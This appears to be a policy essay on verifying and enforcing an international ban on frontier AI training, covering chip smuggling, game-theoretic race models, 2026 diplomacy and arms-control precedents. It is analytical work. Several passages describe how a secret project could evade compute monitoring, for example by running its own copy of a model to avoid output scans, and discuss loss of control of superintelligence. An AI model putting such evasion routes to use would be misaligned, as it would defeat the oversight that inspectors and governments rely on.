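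AI is making it less likely that whistleblowers would expose a secret project. The leading companies are trying to automate their own research, and AI systems already do a growing share of it. Scher expects that they may do all of it by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project could then replace most of its staff with AI systems, leaving fewer people who could report it. Suppose each person who knew about a project independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year would be 63 per cent if a hundred people knew, but less than 10 per cent if only ten did.

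Automation would help inspectors in one way, because reading everything an AI system writes raises far fewer moral and legal objections than spying on a scientist. Companies already scan their models' output for forbidden uses, and they could add AI research to the list. But a secret project could avoid these scans by running its own copy of a model on its own chips. Scher therefore suggests stopping developers from building models that are good at AI research, and stopping the spread of any that exist. That would have been easier a few years ago. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing AI did not obviously speed up the path to superintelligence. They warned that an agreement signed once it did would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. The agreement they drafted therefore becomes less adequate the longer it is delayed.

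### Smuggled, scattered and rented chips

The main real-world test of chip controls has been the American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China, and many have got through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for just under 300,000. The rest depends heavily on Epoch AI's guess that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light, which is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

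Satellites could not reliably find a building holding 1% of those 660,000 chips, but those 6,600 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about six months.

Export controls are harder to enforce than a joint agreement would be, because selling smuggled chips is legal inside China. If China signed an agreement, its own police would have to look for them. But the smuggled chips would already be in the country when it signed, and foreign governments would not know where. There would also be more of them if China signed later. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

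Investigators have learned more from paperwork than from satellites. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Bloomberg reporters found that the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That gap may have an innocent explanation, and the US government has announced no charges against the company. A register of chips would make such comparisons routine.

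Prosecutions may deter smugglers, but they might be too slow to stop a secret training run, which could finish long before a trial. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it with Singapore's help in June 2025, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The criminal investigation is still open. Prosecutors have sent subpoenas to Nvidia, which they are treating as a witness (Reuters' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*, 2026). They have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

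A violator could also spread a training run over many small sites. The chips would lose much of their time exchanging results over slow connections, but engineers keep reducing the loss. The Scher draft would make this illegal, because it counts machines that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have little chance of noticing any one site. A hundred unregistered machines of 16 chips each, at a tenth of their normal efficiency, would still reach 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days. Somebody would have to buy those 1,600 chips, though, so sales records are again a better clue than buildings.

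Renting chips, by contrast, was mostly legal until recently. Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips could use them over the internet in data centres abroad. The US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had advised that a company renting out computing power was not exporting anything. A new rule to close this gap took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) describes it as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

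Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the threshold, equal to about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work count as one, and existing services have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership and treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

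The remote access rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act alone.

The rule is also much looser than the Scher draft. A customer renting 760 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks, though a run of 10^26 would take more than four years. The rule is meant to hold back Chinese companies, and an American company could rent as many chips as it liked. It would help a future ban mainly by requiring cloud companies to find out who their customers are and how much computing each one uses. Rented chips should be easier to police than owned ones, because the cloud company keeps records and has a business to lose. Under the Scher draft, the cloud company's chips would be in a monitored site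 anyway, and inspectors would see its customers' work along with everyone else's.

### Which violations would be seen

A company almost certainly could not hide an attempt to train a successor to today's largest models, because it would need tens of thousands of chips, as much power as a town, and hundreds of employees, any of whom could report it. Inspectors would probably also catch forbidden training at a declared civilian site, provided they were on site and could switch the chips off. They would be less likely to catch it at a military site.

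It is unclear whether a ban could be enforced against a government project with between 1,000 and 10,000 hidden chips. Such a project could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in four months with 10,000 chips, or in about three years with 1,000. Satellites might miss it, and other countries would then have to rely on an informer, an intercepted message or a gap in the sales records. Smuggling cases suggest that such clues turn up, though often late.

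Inspectors would miss most small violations, such as a start-up retraining a published model or a few researchers testing a new method on eight chips. That would be tolerable for the first few years. With 2025 methods, 16 chips would need 200 years to match that year's largest training runs, so a group with that few chips could not secretly build a frontier model. Whether small violations remained tolerable would depend on how well the research ban worked and how much AI could already do when the agreement began.

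A higher limit would be easier to enforce. To stop anyone from reaching 10^24 FLOP within a year, governments would have to find every cluster of more than about 32 H100s, which they cannot do. For 10^26 FLOP, they would have to find clusters of more than about 3,200, which is difficult but realistic. However, the higher limit would leave a smaller safety margin, because the permitted models would be much closer to whatever level is dangerous. The Scher draft has a wider margin, but at the lower end it relies on people obeying the law. Many domestic laws work that way, because most companies obey and a few unpunished offenders do limited harm. Rival governments would find this harder to accept, since neither would know what the other was doing with undetected chips.

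## Would rival states agree, and keep their word?

Governments that decline to restrain AI usually argue that a country that stops alone loses its lead and prevents nothing, because a rival builds the same system a little later. People who want a halt concede much of this. Even Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone would gain only about six months.

Opponents of a ban also argue that a treaty would fail, since each signatory would do better by cheating. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They accept that racing is sometimes the rational choice whatever the other side does, and work out when it is not. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and one, Anthony Aguirre, heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a prohibition.

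### When restraint holds

Roussel and colleagues model two countries, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses. Pausing means developing it slowly, with every possible precaution, so a country that pauses may still get there first. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of the system, which ruins both countries. They base the 15 per cent loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

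The table applies their formula to two equally matched countries. Each values its own safe victory at 100 and its rival's at nothing, which is the harshest assumption the model allows. At the paper's low setting for technical uncertainty, a country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

| What the two countries do | Payoff to the first country if losing control costs 100 | Payoff if losing control costs 200 |
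|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 |
| The first races, the second pauses | 57 | 45 |
| The first pauses, the second races | 6 | −6 |
| Both race | 28 | 13 |

The 57, for example, comes from multiplying an 82 per cent chance of winning by 70, the average value of a win that carries a 15 per cent chance of losing 100.

When the harm from losing control of AI is set at 100, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores higher by racing, whether its rival pauses (57 against 50) or races (28 against 6), so both race and get 28, although both would prefer the 50 they would get if both paused. When the harm is set at 200, each country does best by doing what its rival does. Pausing is better if the rival pauses (50 against 45), and racing is better if the rival races (13 against −6). Each would then keep an agreement to pause if it were sure enough that the other would too. It would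 have to be about 79 per cent sure when the harm is 200, but only about 20 per cent sure when it is 500.

A joint pause can hold only if a government counts a catastrophe as a loss of more than about 160. A government that thought human extinction was a real possibility would surely put the loss far higher. But the threshold depends heavily on the 15 per cent risk from racing. If a government believed the risk was 2 per cent, and racing gained it the same speed, the loss would have to be more than 1,800 before a joint pause could hold. So two governments could agree on how bad a catastrophe would be but disagree on how likely it is, and the one that thought it less likely could have a strong reason to cheat.

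The model also overstates the appeal of a permanent ban. Its payoff of 50 assumes that two countries that pause will still reach superintelligence eventually and safely, with an even chance of being first. A permanent ban would instead preserve the present balance of power. A government that valued this at less than 45 would break the agreement even in the right-hand column.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the contest is not a prisoner's dilemma. They think people who describe it that way overestimate the gains from winning, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. The second point is a good one, because the dilemma's payoff table treats the rival's choice as fixed, while real governments watch each other and respond.

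### What verification changes

Roussel and colleagues build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which allows any number of competing teams. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

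In the first case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Each of *n* teams then chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1, which is total safety. If μ is 1 and enmity (*e*) is at its maximum, two teams each choose 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams makes them both choose total safety.

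If every team can see every other team's skill, the risk with two fully hostile teams rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The leader takes only as much care as its margin over the runner-up allows, and two teams that are level take almost none.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger comes from knowing how able a rival is. Data-centre inspections mainly show whether a rival is keeping to a limit, and the model includes no such limit, so its result does not directly count against inspections. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race. Their result is still a reason to design inspections that confirm compliance while revealing as little as possible about how close a rival is to a breakthrough.

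*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. That number is less alarming than it looks, because very few of these programmes could have assembled the chips for a frontier training run.

The economics paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms. Either can stop for good at any moment, and the risk of disaster grows with the most advanced technology either has built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If each learns this only after a very long delay, both may never stop, in which case disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

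Faster detection can sometimes discourage firms from stopping. Suppose each firm partly trusts the other to be reasonable. Once detection is fast enough that a firm loses little by waiting to see whether its rival has really stopped, each would prefer to stop second, and neither goes first. Stopping early makes sense again only when detection becomes faster still. One remedy is to remove the option of going second, for instance by having both countries shut down their largest training runs on the same day with inspectors already in the buildings.

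*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the problem of models that companies keep to themselves. The longer a firm can hide what it has built, the bigger the lead it can gain before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break a mutual slowdown. Inspection is therefore useful roughly in proportion to how many months it takes off a cheat's head start. If a hidden cluster needed four months to finish a frontier training run, finding it after one month would remove most of the reason for building it.

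None of this would make an agreement hold in the left-hand column of the table, where each country would rather race even if it were certain that the other had stopped. Inspectors can only report cheating, so an agreement would also need a penalty. Cheating gains 7 points, so a penalty worth slightly more than that would be enough if inspectors caught every violation, and one worth about 15 would be enough if they caught half. Either penalty would have to take effect before the cheating country had won the race.

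### Where governments stand in December 2026

On 23 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for international rules on AI, at a session France had convened. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). He also wanted common standards for testing whether people could misuse a model or lose control of it. He asked for better verification and international reporting of serious incidents as well (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). None of his proposals would cap the size of a training run. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and reminded the council that rival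 countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before (The Times of Israel, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*).

The United States refused. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures. He also told the council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Most of Amodei's list consists of ways to understand the technology better, which makes this an odd objection to it.

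China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded more welcoming, asking for closer international cooperation, emergency response and better regulation. But he warned against forming a technological clique and forcing other countries to take sides, and urged governments to promote open-source models. A model can't be withdrawn once it is published, so a country committed to publishing its best models would find it awkward to sign a ban. Britain, which will lead the G20 in 2027, promised to make a single set of global safety standards central to its programme.

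Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, at the White House the next day. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence". Trump ruled out going further, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China by at least a year and perhaps two (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

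If Trump is right about the lead, the argument for racing is weaker than its supporters think, because a country a year or more ahead could stop for six months and still be in front. The model of Roussel and colleagues also gives the leader less reason to race than the country behind. If one side has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both take equal care, it will join a pause once the harm from losing control reaches about 40 on the model's scale, while the other holds out until it reaches about 280. Yet in 2026 the leading country refused to slow down. Either Trump is less sure of the lead than he says, or he thinks the danger is very small. His later remark that AI is "almost completely good" fits the second explanation.

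Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that even for the warning channel, each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to pass on (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be near the most that relations between the two countries allow, since China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

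The talks moved a little further in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent reported that they had also agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation. No written statement from the meeting includes that promise (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would check it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In Xinhua's account, Xi asked only that the two countries keep AI under human control. Bessent added that the promise would not affect the competition for supremacy. The new American rule on rented chips took effect the same week.

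Other governments have made commitments without the two that matter most. France gathered leaders and AI executives on 9 November for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Signatories promised a common framework for testing advanced models, a public archive of results, and early warnings of serious incidents. Developers are to build shutdown mechanisms into their systems, and governments are to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

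NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The United States did not sign, although Bessent had attended the meeting, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Britain and Japan were also missing from the list, though their leaders had attended. According to President Emmanuel Macron, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had joined by 23 November.

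That day UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened a summit in Barbados by asking member states to develop, "within the next year", a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that by the close he was calling for states to begin discussions on one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and repeated the point in Shenzhen.

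### Countries that stay outside

If Washington and Beijing agreed, they would still have to get other countries to comply. The Scher draft relies first on export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, then on diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. Export controls are the most promising of these, because so few companies can make the chips. But when one country imposes them alone, they can encourage the target to make its own chips. Bessent says that Chinese companies now order few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own supply (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thinks China is many years behind. Once it caught up, an agreement without China would lose its best means of pressure on third countries, which could buy Chinese chips instead.

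Countries could also use access to their markets as leverage. Macron wants them to admit only companies that accept the principles of the Paris Call, and Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asks every country to shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. This would work on a firm that sells chatbots in Europe but would do little to deter a government that wanted superintelligence for its army.

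Sanctions are also slow. A country that expelled inspectors while holding 100,000 H100-equivalents could in principle repeat one of 2025's largest training runs in about twelve days, and in practice within some weeks. Sanctions have rarely changed a government's mind that quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and write that if governments dismantled the chips and factories instead of monitoring them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. Their plan leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI, and because governments are more likely to accept a milder plan.

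Sabotage is a faster threat. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described it in the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now the head of AI at Meta. They expect that if any state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would act to stop it, first by spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and if necessary by attacking power plants or data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position. They advise governments to make the threat explicit and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

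This kind of deterrence is attractive because it needs no treaty. Carrying out the threat would also do far less damage than a nuclear war, so a rival might find it easier to believe. But large training runs look much alike, so a government would have to guess which one was the bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. A treaty with a compute threshold gives a clearer signal, since a country that exceeds the limit or turns inspectors away has plainly broken its word.

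### Could enforcement start a war?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made the bluntest case for force in *Time* magazine in 2023, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Critics object that this risks a well-understood catastrophe to avoid a speculative one. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is an act of war, and the attacker would probably act in a hurry and on poor evidence. A powerful state could also invent a violation as a pretext for an attack.

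Defenders of enforcement reply that a credible threat seldom has to be carried out. That is a fair point where the limit is public and inspectors can see who has crossed it, but much less so where the evidence is secret. Defenders add that force would be a last resort, since the Scher draft requires sanctions first except in an emergency. But a government able to bomb a training run could nearly always call it an emergency.

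A better reply is that the race itself could lead to war. Scher and colleagues warn that advanced AI may undermine nuclear deterrence and reward whoever strikes first. A government convinced that its rival was weeks from permanent supremacy might attack with or without a treaty, and inspections would give it another way to check whether its fear was justified. This argument should persuade anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks it would be decisive. It would not reassure a government that regards AI as an ordinary industry, because without a treaty that government would not have gone to war over a data centre.

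In practice, outsiders could use force only against countries that cannot retaliate severely. The United States and China could credibly threaten each other only with resuming training, a milder penalty. Fudenberg and Koh show that the prospect of a renewed race can sometimes be enough to keep competitors coordinated. That threat deters only a government that prefers a continued halt to a race, and the current American government says it would rather race.

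## What have controls on other technologies achieved?

Governments have restrained dangerous technologies before, sometimes together with rivals they distrusted. Five attempts can help judge plans to control AI: the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the limits that biologists have set on their own experiments. Their results vary widely. The Montreal Protocol almost ended production of the main chemicals it covers. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons, then built the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

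### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire any. In return, those five countries promise to work towards disarmament, and the other members can get help with nuclear power. Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rely mostly on governments declaring their uranium and plutonium, which inspectors then measure to check whether any is missing. The agency counts 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for a bomb.

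In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, according to the Washington think tank CSIS (*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*). More than 190 countries have signed the treaty, and none has built a weapon while under its inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. South Africa built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and disclosed this publicly in 1993, according to SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute.

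Iraq came closest to cheating successfully. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year, but they checked only the buildings Iraq had declared, which covered little more than a quarter of the site. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council sent inspectors back with much wider powers. Iraq at first denied having any material usable in weapons, but within three months it had admitted to several secret methods of enriching uranium and to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. Some experts later judged that Iraq might have been less than a year from a nuclear test.

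*IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) described how inspectors found Iraq's hidden uranium enrichment equipment. At Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, they noticed that the electricity supply was far larger than such a factory needed. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs that they had buried before the inspectors came. The discs were magnets for *calutrons*, which enrich uranium by separating its isotopes magnetically. When guards at a military camp refused the inspectors entry, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back gate. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment.

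People hope that power use will help expose secret data centres. It was a good clue in Iraq, but inspectors saw it only after a war had given them access. The United States had abandoned calutrons in the 1940s as inefficient, but Iraq used them anyway because it did not much care about cost. A secret AI project might similarly accept slow, wasteful training on scattered chips.

According to PNNL, an American government laboratory, the cases of Iraq and North Korea showed that the IAEA was not equipped to find undeclared nuclear activity. The agency responded by checking whether countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. A stronger inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, followed in 1997, and 133 countries have concluded one. Even so, the agency largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

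Inspectors in North Korea found a discrepancy in its nuclear declaration, but governments failed to stop the country from building a bomb. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992. They soon found that its nuclear waste did not match the plutonium it had declared. IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records that the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites in February 1993 and North Korea refused. The Security Council called on it to comply. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium plants in exchange for new power reactors, but broke down in 2002 after the Americans said that North Korea had admitted to a separate uranium programme. That December North Korea cut the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and sent the inspectors home. The next month it became the only member ever to announce that it was leaving the treaty,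 as International Peace Institute (2010) notes, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test 13 years after it was found in breach of its nuclear commitments. Other governments used that time for sanctions, bargaining and threats, none of which prevented the test. If a country broke an AI agreement by using 10,000 hidden chips, other governments might have four months to respond.

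The treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without agreement in May 2026, for the third time in a row. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on naming Iran in the final text, while Iran objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February (Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026)). After those attacks, a government asked to open its data centres could reasonably wonder whether inspection would protect it or only give its enemies a list of targets.

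### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, a decision Bill Joy later held up as a model for relinquishing dangerous technologies. A few months earlier, Britain had proposed a treaty banning the weapons, with a draft that also prohibited research and provided for on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer these weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

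Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research and production facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some were factories that could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. An anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

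The first major defector from the Soviet germ weapons programme, the director of one of its main laboratories, reached Britain in October 1989. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with Moscow up to fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. In 1992 a Russian deputy foreign minister admitted that banned work had continued until that March (The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*). The United States and Britain believed it was still going on in September. Russia then promised to open its military laboratories, but talks on how to do it collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

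This is an awkward precedent for plans that rely on whistleblowers. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If one in ten thousand had told the West each year, there would have been several reports a year rather than a long silence. But Soviet citizens could not easily leave, and secrecy within the programme was tight. According to National Defense University, even managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions. An engineer at a Californian AI company would find it much easier to talk, though one at a secret Chinese or American military project might not.

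The lack of inspectors also hurt the side that was telling the truth. Leitenberg describes an American deception scheme that used a double agent to feed the Soviets false reports that the United States was still making germ weapons after 1969. Officials stopped it in 1971, and he doubts that it affected Soviet decisions. But if Soviet leaders believed the reports, the treaty gave the Americans no way to disprove them.

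The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has helped make biological weapons shameful, and no government now defends having them. SIPRI describes a strong norm against them that countries have struggled to turn into effective institutions. The United States rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists verification among the subjects that a working group still has to settle before the next review conference in 2027. The group's last session opens on 7 December 2026.

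### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers many chemicals that are dangerous but also have ordinary uses, a problem AI lawmakers face too. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. It also sorts chemicals by risk. Sarin has almost no peaceful use, so each country may keep only small amounts for research and similar purposes. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is also used to make plastics, so factories may produce it by the tonne if they report it. A law on AI could combine purpose and quantity in the same way. But nobody can examine a trained model and identify it as dangerous the way a chemist can identify sarin in a sample.

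Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check declared stockpiles and chemical plants. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, destroyed its final chemical munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. OPCW (2023) confirmed that all declared chemical weapons, containing about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, had been destroyed. No treaty other than the Chemical Weapons Convention has eliminated a whole class of weapons under inspection on this scale.

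Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention but kept weapons it had not declared. It joined in September 2013 to avoid American airstrikes, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, that killed more than 1,400 civilians according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. The OPCW later found that Syrian forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in, and in May 2026 they found dozens of bombs and rockets that Assad had never declared. AP (2026) reports that Syria declared 26 sites and that the OPCW suspects another 100. Inspectors had raised 26 questions about Syria's declaration since 2014, and 19 were still open after this summer's work (Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*).

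Syria's chemical disarmament in 2013 was worthwhile because Assad could not use the 1,300 tonnes he had given up. But the OPCW suspected for years that Syria's declaration of its stockpile was false, and could not reach the evidence until the government changed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes within twelve hours to stop it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no challenge inspection has ever taken place. Governments may fear the embarrassment of finding nothing, or may not want to reveal how they came by their suspicions. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues lists challenge inspections among its ways of finding hidden chips, so part of that search would depend on a tool that members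 of the chemical treaty have not used in nearly thirty years.

Routine inspections have a much better record than inspections prompted by suspicion, because they don't imply that anyone has broken the rules. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year, and they carried out 328 before the visits stopped in 2020. For AI, this favours stationing inspectors permanently in declared data centres over sending them out when somebody raises an alarm.

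### Ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set dates for countries to stop producing and using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which were used at the time in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Every UN member has ratified it. Governments report their own production and trade, and no inspectors check the figures. Members may not trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join, and a fund helps poorer countries convert their factories. Members can speed up the timetable by a vote that binds everyone. An AI agreement would need a similar way to tighten its rules, since its compute thresholds would have to fall as algorithms improve.

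Production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent. UN scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

Scientists discovered the known large breach by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, though governments were reporting almost no production. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency went to China and found foam makers who used CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues, using measuring stations in South Korea and Japan, traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and global emissions soon fell back.

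The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, but illegal CFC-11 production was detected because the gas drifts into air that anyone can sample. A training run leaves no such trace. Detection was also slow, taking about five years from the start of the increase to the first report, but this was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually. The producers were small factories, not a government, so China had little reason to protect them. A small firm that broke an AI agreement by retraining a published model might be a similar case, but a defence ministry would not be.

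### Biologists' own restraint

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with the new technique of gene splicing. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from viruses that cause tumours. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into conditions for its grants in 1976.

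The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months, and the scientists who asked for it were the ones who would have done the experiments. Few laboratories had the technique, and there was not yet a biotechnology industry with investors to satisfy. The feared accidents did not happen, and officials later relaxed the rules. Most of the people who signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause on AI did not work at the leading AI companies. Those companies had customers, rivals and billions of dollars at stake, and none of them stopped.

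Editing the genes of human embryos, which makes changes that pass to the child's descendants, was a harder test for controls. In December 2015 an international summit of scientists in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to create a gene-edited baby until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed that it was right. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets almost the same two conditions. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had used forged ethics papers to get round the rules. Several American scientists had known of his plans and some had tried to dissuade him, but none of them went public.

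A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime. Through 2025, nobody else was known to have repeated the experiment. One known offender in a decade is a good record for a norm covering thousands of scientists. It is much less encouraging for a ban on superintelligence if, as supporters of a ban believe, a single breach could be catastrophic.

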